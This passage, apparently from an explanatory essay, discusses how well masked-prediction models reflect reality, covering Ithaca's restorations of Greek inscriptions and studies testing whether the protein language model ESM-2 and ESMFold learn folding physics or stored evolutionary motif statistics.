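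Ithaca's predictions can differ from the opinions in its data, at least about dates. Assael and colleagues removed a group of Athenian decrees that their collection dated to before 446/5 BC, then trained Ithaca on the rest. It dated the decrees to 421 BC on average, close to the dates that recent scholarship favours. But historians still disagree about these decrees, so this result too shows that Ithaca matches one group of experts.

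The same limit applies to the test on real damage, an Athenian decree about an alliance with the Thessalians that is missing 378 characters. Ithaca's restoration differed from an authoritative scholarly edition in 45 places, compared with 74 for Pythia. Wherever Ithaca differed, the edition's reading was among its top 20 predictions. The editors were also restoring missing text, so the comparison measures how closely Ithaca agrees with them. A newly found fragment that fits the break, or a second copy of the decree, would supply the actual words and be a fair test of any model that had not trained on the new text.

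### What hidden amino acids reveal about shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. Reading the string is much easier than measuring the three-dimensional shape the chain folds into. *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic level protein structure with a language model* (Lin, Akin and colleagues, 2022) describes ESM-2, a model trained at Meta that treats these strings as BERT treats sentences. *‘Bingo’* explains that ESM-2 learns to predict a random 15% of the amino acids. According to *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge*, it saw about 65 million different sequences in training. The largest version has 15 billion parameters.

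ESM-2's predictions for a masked position are useful because an amino acid to which the model assigns a low probability is often one that the protein can't tolerate. The review *AI for Biologists* (2026) reports that the probabilities from such models correlate with laboratory measurements of mutations, although the models were never trained on those measurements. More surprisingly, ESM-2 also learns information about the protein's shape, which is a latent variable.

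A model can use the visible parts of a protein to predict a hidden amino acid because parts that touch tend to evolve together. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 10 touches a negatively charged one at position 80. A mutation that reverses one charge may damage the protein unless the other charge reverses too. The two positions therefore tend to change together across related species, so a model predicts position 10 better if it uses position 80.

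Biologists were already using this pattern to predict contacts, meaning pairs of amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein. They line up many related sequences and fit a statistical model of how the positions vary together. One way to fit it is Besag's pseudolikelihood, which amounts to hiding one position at a time and predicting it from the rest. ESM-2 receives only one sequence, so any information it uses about the protein's relatives must be stored in its parameters.

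Lin and colleagues added a second network, the folding trunk, trained on known structures. The combined system, ESMFold, predicts the position of every atom. They used it to predict more than 617 million structures, about 225 million of them with high confidence. Results like these led some people to wonder whether the model had learned the physics of folding.

### Testing for physics

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, compared three explanations. ESM-2 might have learned the physics, stored separate statistics for every protein family, or stored statistics for pairs of short stretches, called motifs, that many families share.

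The first test uses proteins for which physics and a model's stored statistics should lead to different predictions. Cells sometimes produce a version of a protein, called an isoform, that lacks a piece from the middle of a folded region. One isoform of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two of the usual helices. The rest of the protein probably can't keep its usual shape, because the loss exposes water-repelling amino acids that the helices normally cover. A model that had learned how physical forces shape proteins should predict a different shape or no stable shape.

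ESMFold predicted almost exactly the shape that this part has in the complete protein, with a typical deviation of 0.81 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. It produced similar results for many of the 18 isoforms in the study, often with high confidence. Zhang and colleagues had no laboratory measurements of the isoforms' real shapes, so the argument that these predictions are wrong relies on what chemists know about exposed water-repelling surfaces. AlphaFold2, which uses a whole set of related sequences as input, made the same mistake, so masked prediction isn't the only possible cause.

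Next they examined ESM-2 without the folding trunk. They changed each amino acid in a protein to every alternative and recorded how the predictions at all other positions shifted. If a change at position 10 strongly affected the prediction at position 80, they counted the two as linked. For 1,431 proteins, they checked the strongest links between distant positions against the known structures. On average, 80% were real contacts, compared with 67% for a classical statistical model fitted to related sequences. The strengths of the links also resembled those in the classical model, which suggests ESM-2 had learned much the same statistics.

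To find out how ESM-2 stores information about contacts, researchers masked all of a protein except two stretches of 11 amino acids that touch in the folded shape. They then revealed more of the chain, either next to the two stretches or at random positions. Revealing the neighbours was about three times as effective at restoring the predicted contacts. For stretches close together in the chain, about 16 neighbours on each side were enough to restore the contacts in half of the cases. The contacts often appeared suddenly. In a starch-binding protein, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices with 13 neighbours visible on each outer side, but predicted the full contact with 14.

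This result favours the motif explanation, since a model that had to recognise the whole protein should have gained about as much from amino acids scattered along the chain. It isn't conclusive, because Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an unbroken stretch may also identify the protein better than scattered amino acids do. The masks also hid far more of the chain than those used in training. About nine tenths of the starch-binding protein was still hidden when the contact appeared, so the exact number of neighbours may reflect the unfamiliar masks as much as the size of a motif.

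A rough calculation makes it plausible that ESM-2 stores statistics about which amino acids occur together in each protein family. For 20,000 families with an average length of 256, a table covering every pair of positions and every pair of amino acids would need 261 billion numbers. A table covering only about four contacts per position would need 4 billion, which is close to the size at which ESM-2 stops improving much, around 3 billion parameters. Sharing motifs between families would reduce the number needed further.

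### Later evidence

If ESM-2 depends on stored statistics, it should do worse on proteins unlike those it has seen. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, tested 29 proteins that had no close match in a large sequence database and whose structures became public after ESM-2's training data were collected. Contact predictions were 30 to 36 percentage points less accurate for these proteins than for those from Zhang and colleagues' collection. Thorstenson treats this gap as an upper limit on the effect of familiarity, because the new proteins were probably also harder to predict.

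Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, questioned whether these models work like the classical ones. They renamed the amino acids throughout a family of proteins, as in a simple cipher, so that every A might become a W. This preserves all the information about which positions vary together. The table shows how many of its original contacts each model still predicted.

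| Model | Swaps between similar amino acids | Random renaming |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (650 million parameters) | 65.5% | 1.5% |
| MSA Transformer | 53.6% | 14.7% |
| AMPLIFY | 41.4% | 5.6% |
| Classical statistical model | 100% | 100% |

This result is less damaging to ESM-2 than it looks, because a renamed sequence is a different protein, which would fold differently or not at all. Even a model with perfect knowledge of physics would change its answer, and a model that had stored statistics about motifs would no longer recognise them. The test is more informative for MSA Transformer, which takes the whole renamed family as input and so had everything the classical model needed. Its failure shows that it doesn't simply calculate which positions vary together. All three networks did much better when similar amino acids were swapped, so they have learned something about chemical types.

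*AI for Biologists* concludes that models like ESM-2 group chemically similar amino acids by charge and attraction to water but don't represent the forces that fold a protein chain. A 2026 preprint, *Protein Language Models Encode Evolutionary Grammar but Conflate Topological and Thermodynamic Phases*, found that ESM-2 tends to confuse knotted proteins, proteins that switch between shapes and proteins with no fixed shape, because their sequences have similar statistics.

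The folding trunk shows better evidence of physical reasoning. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) altered ESMFold's internal values as if two neighbouring helices carried opposite charges. This could turn the helices into a hairpin, in which two strands lie side by side, as they might if the charges attracted each other. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them apart. But the trunk learned from known structures, and copying internal values from one protein to another changed the predicted shape much less often in ESM-2 than in the trunk. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) also found that the trunk adds information about how amino acids relate to one another that is hard to recover from ESM-2's output. ESMFold's use of charge is therefore weak evidence that masked prediction taught ESM-2 any physics.

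Biohub (2026), the research organisation that developed ESM-2's successor, ESMC, takes the opposite view. It says the model learned the physical rules of proteins by training on 2.8 billion sequences. Its researchers used ESMFold2, a structure predictor based on ESMC, to design proteins that attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36–88% of the small designs worked, as did 15–29% of those based on antibodies. The successful designs had little similarity to known sequences, so the system wasn't just retrieving existing proteins.

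The model could still have combined familiar motifs in new ways, which would produce new and useful proteins without any knowledge of physical forces. This may not matter much to someone designing a drug, because laboratory tests will rule out the designs that fail. It matters more to a biologist studying a shortened protein like the myoglobin isoform, who may have no evidence about its shape except a confident prediction.
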